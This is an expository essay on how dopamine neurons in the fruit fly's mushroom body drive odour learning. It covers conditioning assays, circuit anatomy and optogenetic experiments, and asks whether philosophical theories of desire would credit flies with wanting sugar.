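# Dopamine and value learning in the insect mushroom body: reinforcement learning and the question of desire

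## How a fruit fly learns that a smell means sugar or shock

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* can learn in a minute or so that a smell goes with sugar or with an electric shock. It then approaches the smell that came with sugar and avoids the one that came with the shock. This learning happens mainly in the mushroom body, a paired structure in the insect brain where smells and other cues become linked to reward or punishment. The link depends on dopamine. When the fly meets something good or bad, certain neurons release this chemical into the mushroom body, where it changes the connections between other neurons. Dopamine has a similar role in mammals, but the fly's circuit is small enough for researchers to map it cell by cell and to switch many of its neurons on and off. The circuit is also relevant to philosophy, because one theory holds that to desire something is to have it drive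 roughly this kind of learning.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from a procedure that Tully and Quinn introduced in *Classical conditioning and retention in normal and mutant Drosophila melanogaster* (1985). They shut about 150 flies in a chamber, blew two odours through it one after the other, and gave twelve electric shocks during the first. This is classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, in which an outcome, here the shock, follows a cue, here the smell, whatever the animal does. In instrumental conditioning the outcome depends on the animal's own behaviour, as it did in the older fly method that Tully and Quinn replaced. The standard experiment therefore lets a fly learn what a smell predicts, but not that some action of its own brings sugar or prevents a shock.

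Laboratories still follow this procedure closely. In *Light Exposure Ameliorates Tau-Induced Deficits via Adenosine Signaling and Mitochondrial Quality Control*, 50 to 60 flies spend a minute in a tube with an electrified copper grid while the odour 3-octanol flows through. During that minute they get twelve 90-volt shocks, each lasting 1.25 seconds. After 30 seconds' rest, they are exposed to a second odour, 4-methylcyclohexanol, for a minute without shocks. The flies then have two minutes to choose between the two odours, one in each arm of a T-shaped maze.

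Flies have to be hungry to learn that a smell means sugar. The protocol in *Sequential formation of Drosophila circuit asymmetry via prolonged structural plasticity* starves them for 20 hours, then gives them a minute of one odour with wet filter paper and a minute of the other with paper soaked in sugar solution. The choice test is the same and takes place in complete darkness.

The experimenters count the flies in each arm and work out a preference score. After shock training it is

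score = (flies in the unpaired odour − flies in the shocked odour) ÷ (all flies in both arms)

If 40 of 50 flies end up in the unpaired odour and 10 in the shocked one, the score is (40 − 10)/50, or 0.6. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means every fly avoided the shocked odour. After sugar training the subtraction is reversed, so that a positive score still means successful learning.

Flies might like one of the odours better, so experimenters train a second group with the roles of the odours swapped and average the two scores, as in *Functional characterization of dopamine transporter in vivo using Drosophila melanogaster behavioral assays*. A preference for octanol raises one score and lowers the other, so averaging roughly cancels it out. The averaged score still measures only where the flies ended up as a group, not how any of them got there.

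### From the antenna to the Kenyon cells

An odour such as octanol excites sensory neurons in the fly's antennae and in a smaller pair of smell organs near the mouth. A single receptor gene determines which odours each neuron responds to. All the neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same glomerulus, one of 51 small knots of tissue for smell in a region called the antennal lobe. From each glomerulus, usually three or four projection neurons carry the signal deeper into the brain, to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn, which researchers associate mainly with unlearned responses.

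In the mushroom body, the projection neurons connect to the Kenyon cells. Li, Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020), using a connectome, a wiring diagram built from electron-microscope images. They found 1,927 Kenyon cells on the right side of one female fly's brain. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six projection neurons on average and fires only when several of them are active together. A single large inhibitory neuron also reduces activity across all the Kenyon cells. As a result, octanol activates only a small percentage of them, and a different odour activates a largely different set. This separation allows a fly to learn something about octanol without learning the same thing about methylcyclohexanol.

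The number of Kenyon cells varies considerably between flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* describes a later map of a whole female brain, which has 2,597 Kenyon cells on the right and 2,580 on the left, about 30% more than the first brain. The circuit seems to compensate for the extra cells. Most of them belong to one type, and each cell of that type samples between five and six kinds of odour input on average, compared with nearly nine in the first brain.

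*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* describes the smell input to most Kenyon cells as largely random, citing earlier studies. This is disputed, and Li and colleagues found considerable structure in the cells' inputs. To the extent that the wiring is random, the set of Kenyon cells that responds to octanol differs from fly to fly, and nothing about the set marks octanol as good or bad. For the fly to treat the smell as good or bad based on this pattern, something downstream must determine which it is.

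### Compartments and output neurons

The long fibres of the Kenyon cells run side by side through the lobes of the mushroom body, where they contact output neurons that carry signals to the rest of the brain. Dopamine neurons reach the same fibres. The lobes are divided into 15 compartments, and in each one particular dopamine neurons meet particular output neurons.

Li and colleagues analysed 158 dopamine neurons, nearly all of which fall into two clusters. The PPL1 cluster, which mostly signals punishment, has six types, each with one cell on each side of the brain. The PAM cluster, which mostly signals reward, has 15 types with 3 to 26 cells each. They also found 20 types of output neuron that earlier anatomists had described, whose receiving branches lie wholly inside the lobes, and 14 "atypical" types, 12 of them new, that also collect signals from outside the lobes.

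Griffith (2014), in *A big picture of a small brain*, a commentary on the first full map of the compartments, pointed out that some 2,000 Kenyon cells feed only 34 output neurons, so little detail about the smell can get through. Atypical output neurons raise the second number somewhat, but it remains far smaller than the first. The output neurons instead carry valence, a positive or negative sign. Artificially activating one type of output neuron makes flies approach, while activating another makes them turn away.

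Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014), in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, found that the output neurons in reward compartments generally repel flies when active, and that those in punishment compartments attract them. A reward signal sent to neurons that promote avoidance can still lead to approach, because the main effect of dopamine here is to weaken connections.

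### One pairing with sugar, one with shock

If a Kenyon cell is active and dopamine then arrives in a compartment, the connections from that cell to the compartment's output neurons weaken. Connections from silent Kenyon cells do not change. Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) showed this directly in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila* by presenting an odour and switching on specific dopamine neurons. The flies learned, the connections for that odour weakened, and the effect depended strictly on the order of the two events.

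When a hungry fly smells octanol and tastes sugar, its taste neurons detect the sugar and the signal reaches PAM dopamine neurons. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* (Shuai, Sammons and colleagues, 2025) describes the route between them as largely uncharacterised. Some PAM neurons end at the tips of the horizontal lobes, where there is a small group of avoidance-promoting output neurons called M4/6. The Kenyon cells for octanol are active at that moment, so their connections to M4/6 should weaken, and octanol should drive avoidance less the next time the fly smells it.

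In *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) trained flies with sugar and, an hour or two later, measured calcium signals (a stand-in for neural activity) in the receiving branches of some of these neurons. As expected, the response to the rewarded odour, relative to the other odour, was lower than in flies that had smelled both odours without sugar. They then tried to imitate the effect of learning in untrained flies by blocking M4/6. Untrained flies normally avoid a strong odour when the alternative is clean air, but with M4/6 blocked they walked towards methylcyclohexanol at the two weaker concentrations, though not at the strongest. When a red light switched M4/6 on, flies avoided the lit arm of the maze.

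Owald and colleagues propose that the outputs of the mushroom body roughly cancel in an untrained fly, so weakening a smell's drive to the outputs that promote avoidance would make the fly approach it. In a made-up example, octanol drives the approach-promoting and avoidance-promoting outputs with strength 10 each, for a net effect of zero. Sugar training cuts the drive to the avoidance-promoting outputs to 6, which leaves a net effect of 4 in favour of approach, although no connection that promotes approach has grown stronger.

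Shock instead weakens the signal for approach. The most important dopamine neuron here is PPL1-γ1pedc, which shares the γ1pedc compartment with MVP2, an output neuron whose activity attracts flies. In *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, flies received a minute of odour with twelve shocks, and 30 to 60 minutes later that odour drove MVP2 less strongly than it did in flies that had received no shocks. In the made-up numbers, approach falls from 10 to 6 while avoidance stays at 10, so the fly avoids the odour.

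The weakening rule is best read as a description of the net effect in a compartment. Owald and colleagues thought it plausible, but could not be sure, that the change they saw after sugar training lay in the connections from Kenyon cells to M4/6. They also found that shock training raised the relative response of the M4/6 neurons, so weakening is not the only effect of learning. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* reports that the same pairing raised calcium signals at some contacts and lowered them at others, depending on how large the signals were initially.

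Learning involves more than one compartment. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* reports voltage recordings from more than 500 flies. The recordings indicate that two PPL1 neurons control the short-term memory that forms in the first rounds of training. That memory reduces the inhibition of two other PPL1 neurons, which then control whether a long-term memory forms.

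### From output to movement

Activating an output neuron does not produce a fixed sequence of movements. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement*, Aso, Yamada and colleagues (2023) trained flies by pairing an odour with artificial activation of dopamine neurons in one of four sets of reward compartments. All four kinds of training produced a strong preference in a choice between two odours. But when the trained odour came alone on a current of air, only two of the four made flies turn and walk upwind, which is a sensible way to look for the source of a smell.

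The team then searched through many cell types and found a small cluster that they named UpWind Neurons. One output neuron excites these cells, and another, in a reward compartment called α1, inhibits them. Reward learning weakens the odour's drive to the inhibitory neuron. This reduces the inhibition, so the UpWind Neurons respond more to the odour and steer the fly into the wind. Blocking them impaired memory for the reward. This is one complete route from an odour on the antenna to a change of direction. There must be others, and the wiring diagram in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which covers the whole brain and nerve cord of a male fly (166,691 neurons), should make them easier to find.

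### Reward, value and prediction error

Neuroscientists often describe this circuit in terms of reinforcement learning, a framework they share with computer science for studying how a system can improve its choices using only reward and punishment. The reward function specifies how much reward an event gives, with a positive amount for a drop of sugar and a negative amount for a shock. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or an action will lead to. Octanol isn't food and has no reward of its own, but after training it can have a high value because sugar tends to follow it. In the fly, the natural place to look for a value function is in the strengths of the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons.

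A prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Many learning methods change their estimates only in proportion to this error, so they stop learning once the reward matches the prediction.

A model-free system chooses by stored values, so it approaches octanol if octanol has a high value. A model-based system uses a model of the world to predict that octanol leads to sugar, and chooses according to what sugar is worth now. The two can behave identically for a long time, but they differ when something changes, for instance when the animal is no longer hungry. The model-based system can adjust at once, while a purely model-free one keeps its old value until new experience corrects it.

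Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, linked these ideas to real brains using recordings from single dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due. This pattern fits a prediction error rather than a simple response to juice, and it closely matches the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s.

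Recordings alone can't show that an animal learns from such a signal. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, describe a more direct test. Researchers used light to activate a macaque's dopamine neurons after it saw certain objects, and the monkey came to choose those objects over others that brought the same juice without the stimulation. Alikaya and colleagues regard the evidence for prediction errors as overwhelming, but they consider the responses of some dopamine neurons to new or unpleasant things an open problem.

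The weakening rule does not require a prediction error, so we can't assume that all this applies to the fly. A dopamine neuron that fired just as hard for the fiftieth drop of sugar as for the first would weaken the same connections. Li and colleagues found extensive feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons, which could carry a learned prediction. Recordings and behavioural experiments are needed to show whether it does.

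Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, lays out several possibilities for what the fly has learned. The smell might now excite whatever sugar excites, or trigger the same behaviour as sugar. Neither fits well, because a fly eats when it tastes sugar, but turns and searches when it smells the trained odour. The smell might instead have become tied to a particular way of moving, or to a predicted value whose effect on behaviour can depend on the fly's current needs. Webb thinks the predicted-value account is becoming the dominant view.

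Even that view allows two descriptions of a hungry fly walking upwind through octanol. In the first, the fly's goal is sugar, and it follows the smell to get it. In the second, sugar changed some connections in the fly's brain yesterday, and those changed connections steer the fly today, so sugar helped cause the movement but is not its goal. The circuit as described so far is compatible with both, so it doesn't settle whether the fly wants sugar.

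## What different theories of desire would ask of a fly

Whether a hungry fly wants the sugar it walks towards depends partly on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who wants tea, who tends to make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge it to be a good idea. On most theories, one of these effects is essential to desire and the rest are side effects. People mostly show the effects together, so the choice of theory rarely matters in practice, but a fly may well show some without the others.

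On most of these theories, a desire is for a state of affairs, which philosophers write as p. The tea drinker's p is that she drinks tea soon, because owning a cup of tea that she never drinks would not satisfy her. The fly's p would be that it eats sugar soon.

### Dispositions to act

On the simple form of the most widely held theory, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. A person can have such a disposition without acting on it, so someone can want a mango without getting up to buy one. A fly would easily meet this standard. After it learns to associate the smell of octanol with sugar, it follows that smell, which outside the laboratory would often lead it to food.

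The simple theory counts too many tendencies as desires, though. A woman with a stutter tends to stutter, but she doesn't desire to. The theory also makes it hard to identify what the fly desires. There is no sugar in the maze during the choice test, so the trained fly's walking only gets it into one arm. Taken literally, the theory implies that the fly desires to be in that arm.

According to Michael Smith and others, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. A fly would then need something like beliefs about what its actions will bring about, and its actions would have to change when those beliefs changed. If a fly that desired sugar learned that the sugar was now on the left, it should turn left, even if no left turn had ever brought it sugar. The standard odour experiment can't show this, because the sugar arrives whatever the fly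 does.

This version has its own counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nervousness, serves that way. The player fits the definition but doesn't want to double-fault. Other critics point out that a sense of duty can move people to do things they have no desire to do. There are also desires that no action could satisfy, such as the desire never to have been born. Action theorists can reply that these are mere wishes.

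Carruthers argues in *On Being Simple Minded* that for an animal to have a mind, its beliefs and desires must be distinct states, each with a structure that reflects its content, and they must interact in ways that depend on that structure. A butterfly that lands on a leaf to lay her eggs may only be running an innate routine guided by sight. For Carruthers, neither that nor habits learned through conditioning amount to having a mind. By this standard, weakened connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons wouldn't be enough for desire, even if they guided the fly's behavior well.

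Carruthers nevertheless argues that ants and bees have beliefs and desires, because they can do things that conditioning doesn't explain. The Tunisian desert ant, for example, combines the directions and distances it has travelled into a running estimate of where it is relative to its nest. Applying this argument to fruit flies would require evidence that they, too, can do things that conditioning doesn't explain.

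Donald Davidson held that animals without language have no beliefs or desires, because we can't properly state what the content would be in our own concepts. If he were right, no experiment on flies would bear on the question. Carruthers replies that Einstein may have had thoughts nobody else could think, which would still have been thoughts. We can describe an animal's state as a belief about that smell or that patch of food without knowing exactly how the animal conceives of it.

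### What a state is for

A third version of the action-based theory defines a desire by its function. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, David Papineau takes the purpose of a thing to be whatever effect led some past process of selection to favour things of that kind. A desire is then for whatever effect it has the purpose of producing. This solves the problem of the empty maze arm, because if flies have their learning circuit because it led their ancestors to food, the trained fly's state has the purpose of getting food, and arriving in an empty arm does not fulfil that purpose.

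Failure can even be the normal outcome. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the blink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Most desires may also go unfulfilled.

Papineau also allows selection within a single life, as when a pigeon presses a bar because earlier presses brought food. This complicates the case of the flies that Aso, Yamada and colleagues trained by pairing an odour with artificial activation of dopamine neurons. Evolution may have given the resulting state the purpose of leading flies to food, but these flies had never received food with that odour, so a function theorist has to say whether the species' history or the individual fly's history matters.

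Having a function isn't enough to make something a desire, or the blink reflex would be a desire to keep dirt out of the eye. Millikan also requires a desire to be a directive representation, whose function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce what it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. Papineau adds a distinction between the function of desires, which vary so that we pursue different results at different times, and that of beliefs, which vary so that we choose means that work. In a fly, one would look for a state that tracks what the animal needs and a separate state that tracks how to get it.

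A single link from odour to movement might both indicate how things are and direct the fly's behaviour, as Millikan thinks many animal signals do. A hen's food call indicates where the food is and brings the chicks to it, probably without any chick combining a belief with a desire. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations and considers them more primitive than beliefs or desires.

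### Direction of fit

This contrast between describing and directing rests on an idea that philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and should fit the world, while desires are like the list, and the world has to change to fit them.

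Smith tried to make the metaphor more exact. He held that a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer has a perception that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive and dispose whoever has it to bring p about. Suppose a trained fly follows octanol and finds no sugar. By Smith's definition, an expectation of sugar should fade, while a desire for sugar should last and keep the fly searching.

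Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's definition fails for both belief and desire. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road can still believe that the road is dry, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. Smith could say that a perception counts only if the person believes it, but then the definition of belief would be circular. They find the same circularity in versions about how beliefs and desires ought to behave.

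These objections seem strong enough to rule out using direction of fit alone as a laboratory test. A fly that stops following octanol once the sugar stops may have lost an expectation or lost interest. The idea still helps describe what a belief and a desire would each do in the animal.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined a man in a peculiar state that consists only of a disposition to turn on radios. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal, but he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else.

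Quinn concluded that this state gives the man no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that he also has no desire to turn them on. In their view, a basic desire, one that doesn't rest on other desires or beliefs, always gives its owner some reason to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on desire, attribute to Quinn the view that the man has no desire to turn on radios. But in a passage that Smithies and Weiss quote, Quinn says he is "not at all sure" whether the state is a desire.

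The simple action-based theory implies that the man desires to turn on radios. Adding belief to the theory doesn't change this result. As Smithies and Weiss describe him, he enters a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired up with explosives, so his behaviour isn't just a reflex. Function-based theories can avoid the result if nothing ever selected the man's state, since it then has no function. If evolution or learning had favoured the state because it got radios turned on, these theories would face the same problem.

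An action theorist can also accept that the man has the desire but deny that every desire gives a reason, a premise that T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, among others, dispute. So the example doesn't refute action-based theories, but it shows how little they require for a desire. Flies trained by artificial dopamine activation could be in a similar position to the radio man. They head for an odour that never came with food, and we can't tell from their walking whether anything about reaching it matters to them.

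### Pleasure and goodness

According to pleasure-based theories, the radio man lacks a feeling. On these theories, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that p and displeasure when it seems that not p. Galen Strawson supported this kind of view with the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that are rooted to the ground and can't act, but care a great deal about the weather. They seem to have desires without being disposed to act on them.

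In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies revises the definition because some desires vanish as soon as their owner believes they will be satisfied. The revised definition requires pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines p, which is a much harder standard for a fly to meet. An animal that enjoys the sugar in its mouth but can't imagine absent sugar would have likes and dislikes but no desires.

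Activity in dopamine neurons is poor evidence of pleasure. Smithies describes work on rats by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Rats with artificially raised dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. Smithies compares these rats to the radio man. Rats with depleted dopamine took little interest in food, and might starve unless someone fed them, yet they showed the usual signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. Flies may differ from rats, but a burst of dopamine in a fly's brain isn't enough to show that the fly is enjoying something.

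Some evidence suggests that flies have emotion-like states, though it concerns threat, not sugar. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, discusses an experiment in which something resembling an aerial predator repeatedly passed over flies. The more passes it made, the more the flies moved and hopped, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. In another experiment, diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, made flies more willing to explore open spaces they otherwise avoid. Mogensen thinks we can have only limited confidence that flies are conscious, but that emotions may not require consciousness. Strawson and Smithies wouldn't count an unconscious state as pleasure.

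Good-based theories come in two main forms. In one, to desire p is to believe that p is good. David Lewis showed that a version of this view leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, where rational belief and rational desire change by different rules. In the other form, which Stampe and Graham Oddie defend, p only has to appear good to the one who desires it, just as a face can look familiar to someone who believes they have never seen it. This form avoids Lewis's argument.

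Animals are a difficulty for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rats seem to desire to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. The valence carried by the fly's output neurons doesn't show that anything appears good to the fly. The evidence for valence is that flies approach or turn away when these neurons are active, and a signal could cause that without making anything appear good. A more convincing candidate for an appearance of goodness would be a signal that was common to sugar, water and mates and affected more than the direction of walking. Alex Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends a related view and argues that it can accommodate appetites such as hunger, but it is hard to think of a finding that would show that a fly has beliefs about reasons.

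### Combining the signs

On holistic theories, a creature desires p if it has enough of these features, perhaps along with others, such as attention that turns readily to anything that bears on p. In the functionalist form, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of these roles. In the interpretationist form, a desire belongs to the whole organism, and the organism's behaviour has to be rich and coherent enough for us to legitimately interpret the organism as having desires. Carruthers objects that we can interpret even rigidly pre-programmed behaviour in this way. Neither form sets an exact threshold, so a fly could be a borderline case.

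Two further standards come from research on learning. The reward-based theory, which Timothy Schroeder developed from an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The goal-directed criterion, which comes from work on rats by Dickinson and colleagues, requires an action to depend on both knowledge of the result it causes and the current value of that result. Carruthers agrees that rats pass this test, but denies that an animal must pass it to have beliefs and desires. The desert ant's navigation, for example, is neither an innate routine nor a conditioned habit, yet it needn't involve any knowledge of cause and effect.

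Flies learn about sugar only when they are hungry, which raises the separate problem of whether hunger is a desire. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues that hunger is a basic drive, and that experiments on how animals learn the value of food show that drives and desires influence action differently. Shevlin (2017), in *The Lower Bounds of Desire*, argues instead that animals incapable of belief might still have simple desires that work through sensations like hunger and thirst. So if hunger makes a fly follow an odour more eagerly, that alone doesn't show whether the fly desires food.

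The table sets out what each standard would look for.

| Standard | Counts towards a desire for sugar | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based | The fly tends to act in ways that bring it to sugar | Its learned behaviour has no such tendency |
| Belief-involving | It takes a new action once it learns that this leads to sugar | Only past reward and punishment change what it does |
| Function-based | A state that directs it exists because such states led to sugar | The state is a by-product, or one signal both describes and directs |
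| Pleasure-based | It shows signs of pleasure at sugar, or at imagined sugar, apart from seeking it | It seeks sugar with no sign of feeling |
| Good-based | Something in it represents sugar as good | Its valence signals only steer it |
| Functionalist | One inner state plays most of the usual roles of desire | Most of the roles are missing or unconnected |
| Interpretationist | Its behaviour makes sense overall as the pursuit of sugar | Its behaviour stops making sense when conditions change |
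| Reward-based | A representation of sugar drives its reward learning | Nothing that drives the learning represents sugar |
| Goal-directed | Its action depends on the expected result and what that is worth now | The action persists after the result loses its value |

### The same facts, different verdicts

Suppose we knew everything about an imaginary fly. A representation of sugar drives its dopamine neurons, which change connections that steer it towards octanol. It would keep following octanol even if sugar became worthless to it, so its behaviour fails the goal-directed test. It has no separate beliefs about where its actions lead, and it feels nothing. This fly desires sugar according to the simple action-based theory and the reward-based theory, but not according to the belief-involving and pleasure-based theories.

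A second hypothetical fly can no longer learn from reward but still remembers where to find sugar. It works out new routes when the old ones are blocked, and stops going when sugar is no longer worth having. This fly meets the belief-involving and goal-directed standards but not the reward-based one. We can't apply the pleasure-based theory without specifying what the fly feels. People can disagree about whether either fly has desires without being wrong about its biology or behaviour.

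The word "desire" may cover more than one kind of state. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states and thinks that many philosophers have confused the two. Mogensen draws a similar line between being motivated to bring something about and having a positive emotional attitude towards it, and argues that only fulfilling the second kind of desire makes a life go better. On this view, a fly could have desires that explain its behaviour without having the kind that matters for its welfare.

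## Evidence from wiring diagrams and from switching neurons on and off

To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers can make the neurons fire or silence them while the fly learns or chooses. In optogenetics, they give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light makes them fire. In genetic silencing, they give the neurons a gene for a protein that stops them passing signals on. This protein usually works only when the fly is warm, so researchers can silence the neurons for just part of an experiment. If switching the neurons on produces a memory, their activity is enough to produce it. If silencing them prevents a memory from forming, the fly needs them to form it, at least under those conditions.

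### Punishment without a shock

Claridge-Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Writing memories with light-addressable reinforcement circuitry*, replaced the electric shock with light. A camera tracked flies in a small chamber while a different odour flowed in from each end. Whenever a fly entered one particular odour, light switched on some of its dopamine neurons. The flies developed a lasting preference for the other odour. By controlling different sets of dopamine neurons, the team traced the punishment signal to the PPL1 cluster, which contains 12 of the brain's roughly 100,000 cells.

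In this experiment the punishment depended on where the fly walked, whereas in Tully and Quinn's procedure the shocks come regardless of what the fly does. But the team measured a preference between smells, which the fly could acquire without learning what its walking caused.

Activating even one type of PPL1 neuron can be enough to teach flies to avoid an odour. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, the researchers used a heat-sensitive channel to activate PPL1-γ1pedc while flies smelled an odour, and the flies then avoided it. Silencing the same neuron impaired the memory that real shocks produce.

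Other dopamine neurons also contribute to the punishment signal. In *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, Aso, Herb and colleagues (2012) blocked three types of dopamine neuron, one at a time, while flies learned about shocks. Each type contributed only part of the memory, and the parts lasted for different lengths of time. One of the three types belongs to the PAM cluster, so the rule that PAM neurons signal reward has exceptions.

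The effect of a dopamine neuron also depends on when it fires. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, found that a single type of dopamine neuron could create an aversive memory, reduce one, or create an appetitive one, depending on when they activated it relative to the odour. So we can't assume that each dopamine neuron attaches a fixed label of "good" or "bad" to whatever the fly smells.

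### Reward without sugar

Two groups did the corresponding experiments for sugar in 2012. Burke, Huetteroth and colleagues, in *Layered reward signaling through octopamine and dopamine in Drosophila*, gave PAM neurons a channel that opens above 25°C. The flies smelled one odour for two minutes at 23°C, then a second odour for two minutes at 31°C, with no sugar in either tube. In a choice test immediately afterwards, they preferred the second odour. Control flies, which had only part of the genetic machinery, went through the same heating but scored significantly lower, so warmth alone doesn't explain the preference. The method worked with a genetic line covering all of the roughly 130 PAM neurons the team counted, and with one covering only about 40.

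These flies had been on food for four hours before training. Flies normally learn from sugar only when they are hungry, so activating the PAM neurons replaced the sugar and also removed the need for hunger.

When Burke and colleagues silenced the smaller group of PAM neurons, flies learned nothing from arabinose, a sugar that tastes sweet to them but that they can't use as food. With sucrose, which is sweet and nutritious, silencing weakened the memory just after training but didn't remove it. A day later the memory was gone, even when the neurons had been silenced only during training.

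Insect researchers had long regarded another chemical, octopamine, as the reward signal. Activating octopamine neurons produced a memory, but it was gone within three hours, and it didn't form at all in flies with a defective dopamine receptor. Activating PAM neurons produced a memory even in flies that couldn't make octopamine. These results suggest that octopamine relays the sweet-taste signal to dopamine neurons, which then drive learning.

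These results about dopamine in flies may not hold for insects generally. In *Roles of OA1 octopamine receptor and Dop1 dopamine receptor*, crickets with reduced activity of a dopamine receptor gene learned poorly from punishment but normally from reward, which fits earlier evidence that octopamine carries the reward signal in crickets.

Liu, Plaçais and colleagues also found that PAM neurons signal sugar reward, in *A subset of dopamine neurons signals reward for odour memory in Drosophila*, one of two studies behind Neuroscience News' *Dopamine*. Flies needed these neurons to learn from sugar, but not to respond to it by reflex. The reflex can therefore occur without the learning, which matters for any theory that identifies desire with one or the other.

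The neurons also seem to matter mainly during training. In *Shared mushroom body circuits underlie visual and olfactory memories in Drosophila*, researchers trained flies to associate a colour with sugar and tested them half an hour later. Blocking a set of dopamine neurons during training severely impaired the memory, but blocking them after training had no significant effect. This is what one would expect of a teaching signal, and since the cue was a colour, the signal isn't limited to smell.

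### Measuring the weakened connection

Replacing shock or sugar with activation of dopamine neurons shows that these neurons can cause learning, but not what changes in the brain when they do. Most earlier work inferred the change from calcium signals, which measure a neuron's electrical activity only indirectly. Hige and colleagues recorded electrically from MVP2, the attraction-promoting output neuron in the γ1pedc compartment, to measure its input from Kenyon cells before and after training. As the punishment, they activated dopamine neurons with laser light.

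The trained odour's connections to MVP2 became much weaker, while those for control odours did not. Glenn Turner, who led the team, put the average drop at around 80 per cent in Neuroscience News' *Observing Synaptic Plasticity While Flies Learn*. The figure comes from artificial activation, which might be stronger than the response to a real shock, so it may overstate what happens in ordinary learning. *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* recorded from the same neuron and found that training with real shocks also weakened its response to the trained odour.

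Dopamine acted only within its own compartment, and its effects differed between compartments. Hige and colleagues also found that the more Kenyon cells two odours shared, the more the weakening spread from one odour to the other. Training with one odour weakens the connections from the shared cells, which the other odour also uses, so the fly treats the second odour somewhat like the first. The fly doesn't need to judge that the two smells are alike to generalise in this way.

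Dopamine raises the level of a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, inside the Kenyon cells. In most animals where researchers have studied it, cyclic AMP strengthens connections, but in the mushroom body it weakens them when the Kenyon cell is also active.

### Switching on the output neurons

If learning works by changing how strongly an odour activates the output neurons, activating those neurons directly should change behaviour without any odour or training. Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues tested this with about 20 female flies at a time in a round arena 10 cm across. Red light lit two opposite quarters of the arena for 30 seconds, activating the chosen output neurons in any fly that walked there. After a dark interval, the other two quarters lit up, so that a fixed preference for one part of the arena wouldn't distort the result. The team scored preference as in the maze, comparing lit and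 dark quarters instead of the two arms.

They screened lines that together covered 20 of the 22 types of output neuron then known, with 11 to 29 runs per line and 67 for the controls. Some lines made flies avoid the light and others made them seek it. Every type that repelled flies releases glutamate, and every type that attracted them releases GABA or acetylcholine.

Many types of output neuron had little effect when activated alone, and some of the strongest effects came from activating several types together. Activating two groups that both attracted flies, or two that both repelled them, generally produced a stronger response than activating either group alone. Combining an attractive group with a repellent one produced an intermediate response. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on a rough sum over many output neurons, which fits the proposal by Owald and colleagues that learning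 shifts the balance between attraction and repulsion.

The researchers then looked at how flies behaved within 5 mm of the border between light and dark. Flies in which the light activated repelling neurons often turned back when they met it, but not at a fixed moment or in a fixed direction. How strongly the flies of a line preferred or avoided the light correlated closely with which side they left the border on (0.91), and hardly at all with changes in their walking speed (0.13). Inside a uniformly lit area the flies walked normally. Activating these neurons therefore biases a choice that the rest of the brain carries out.

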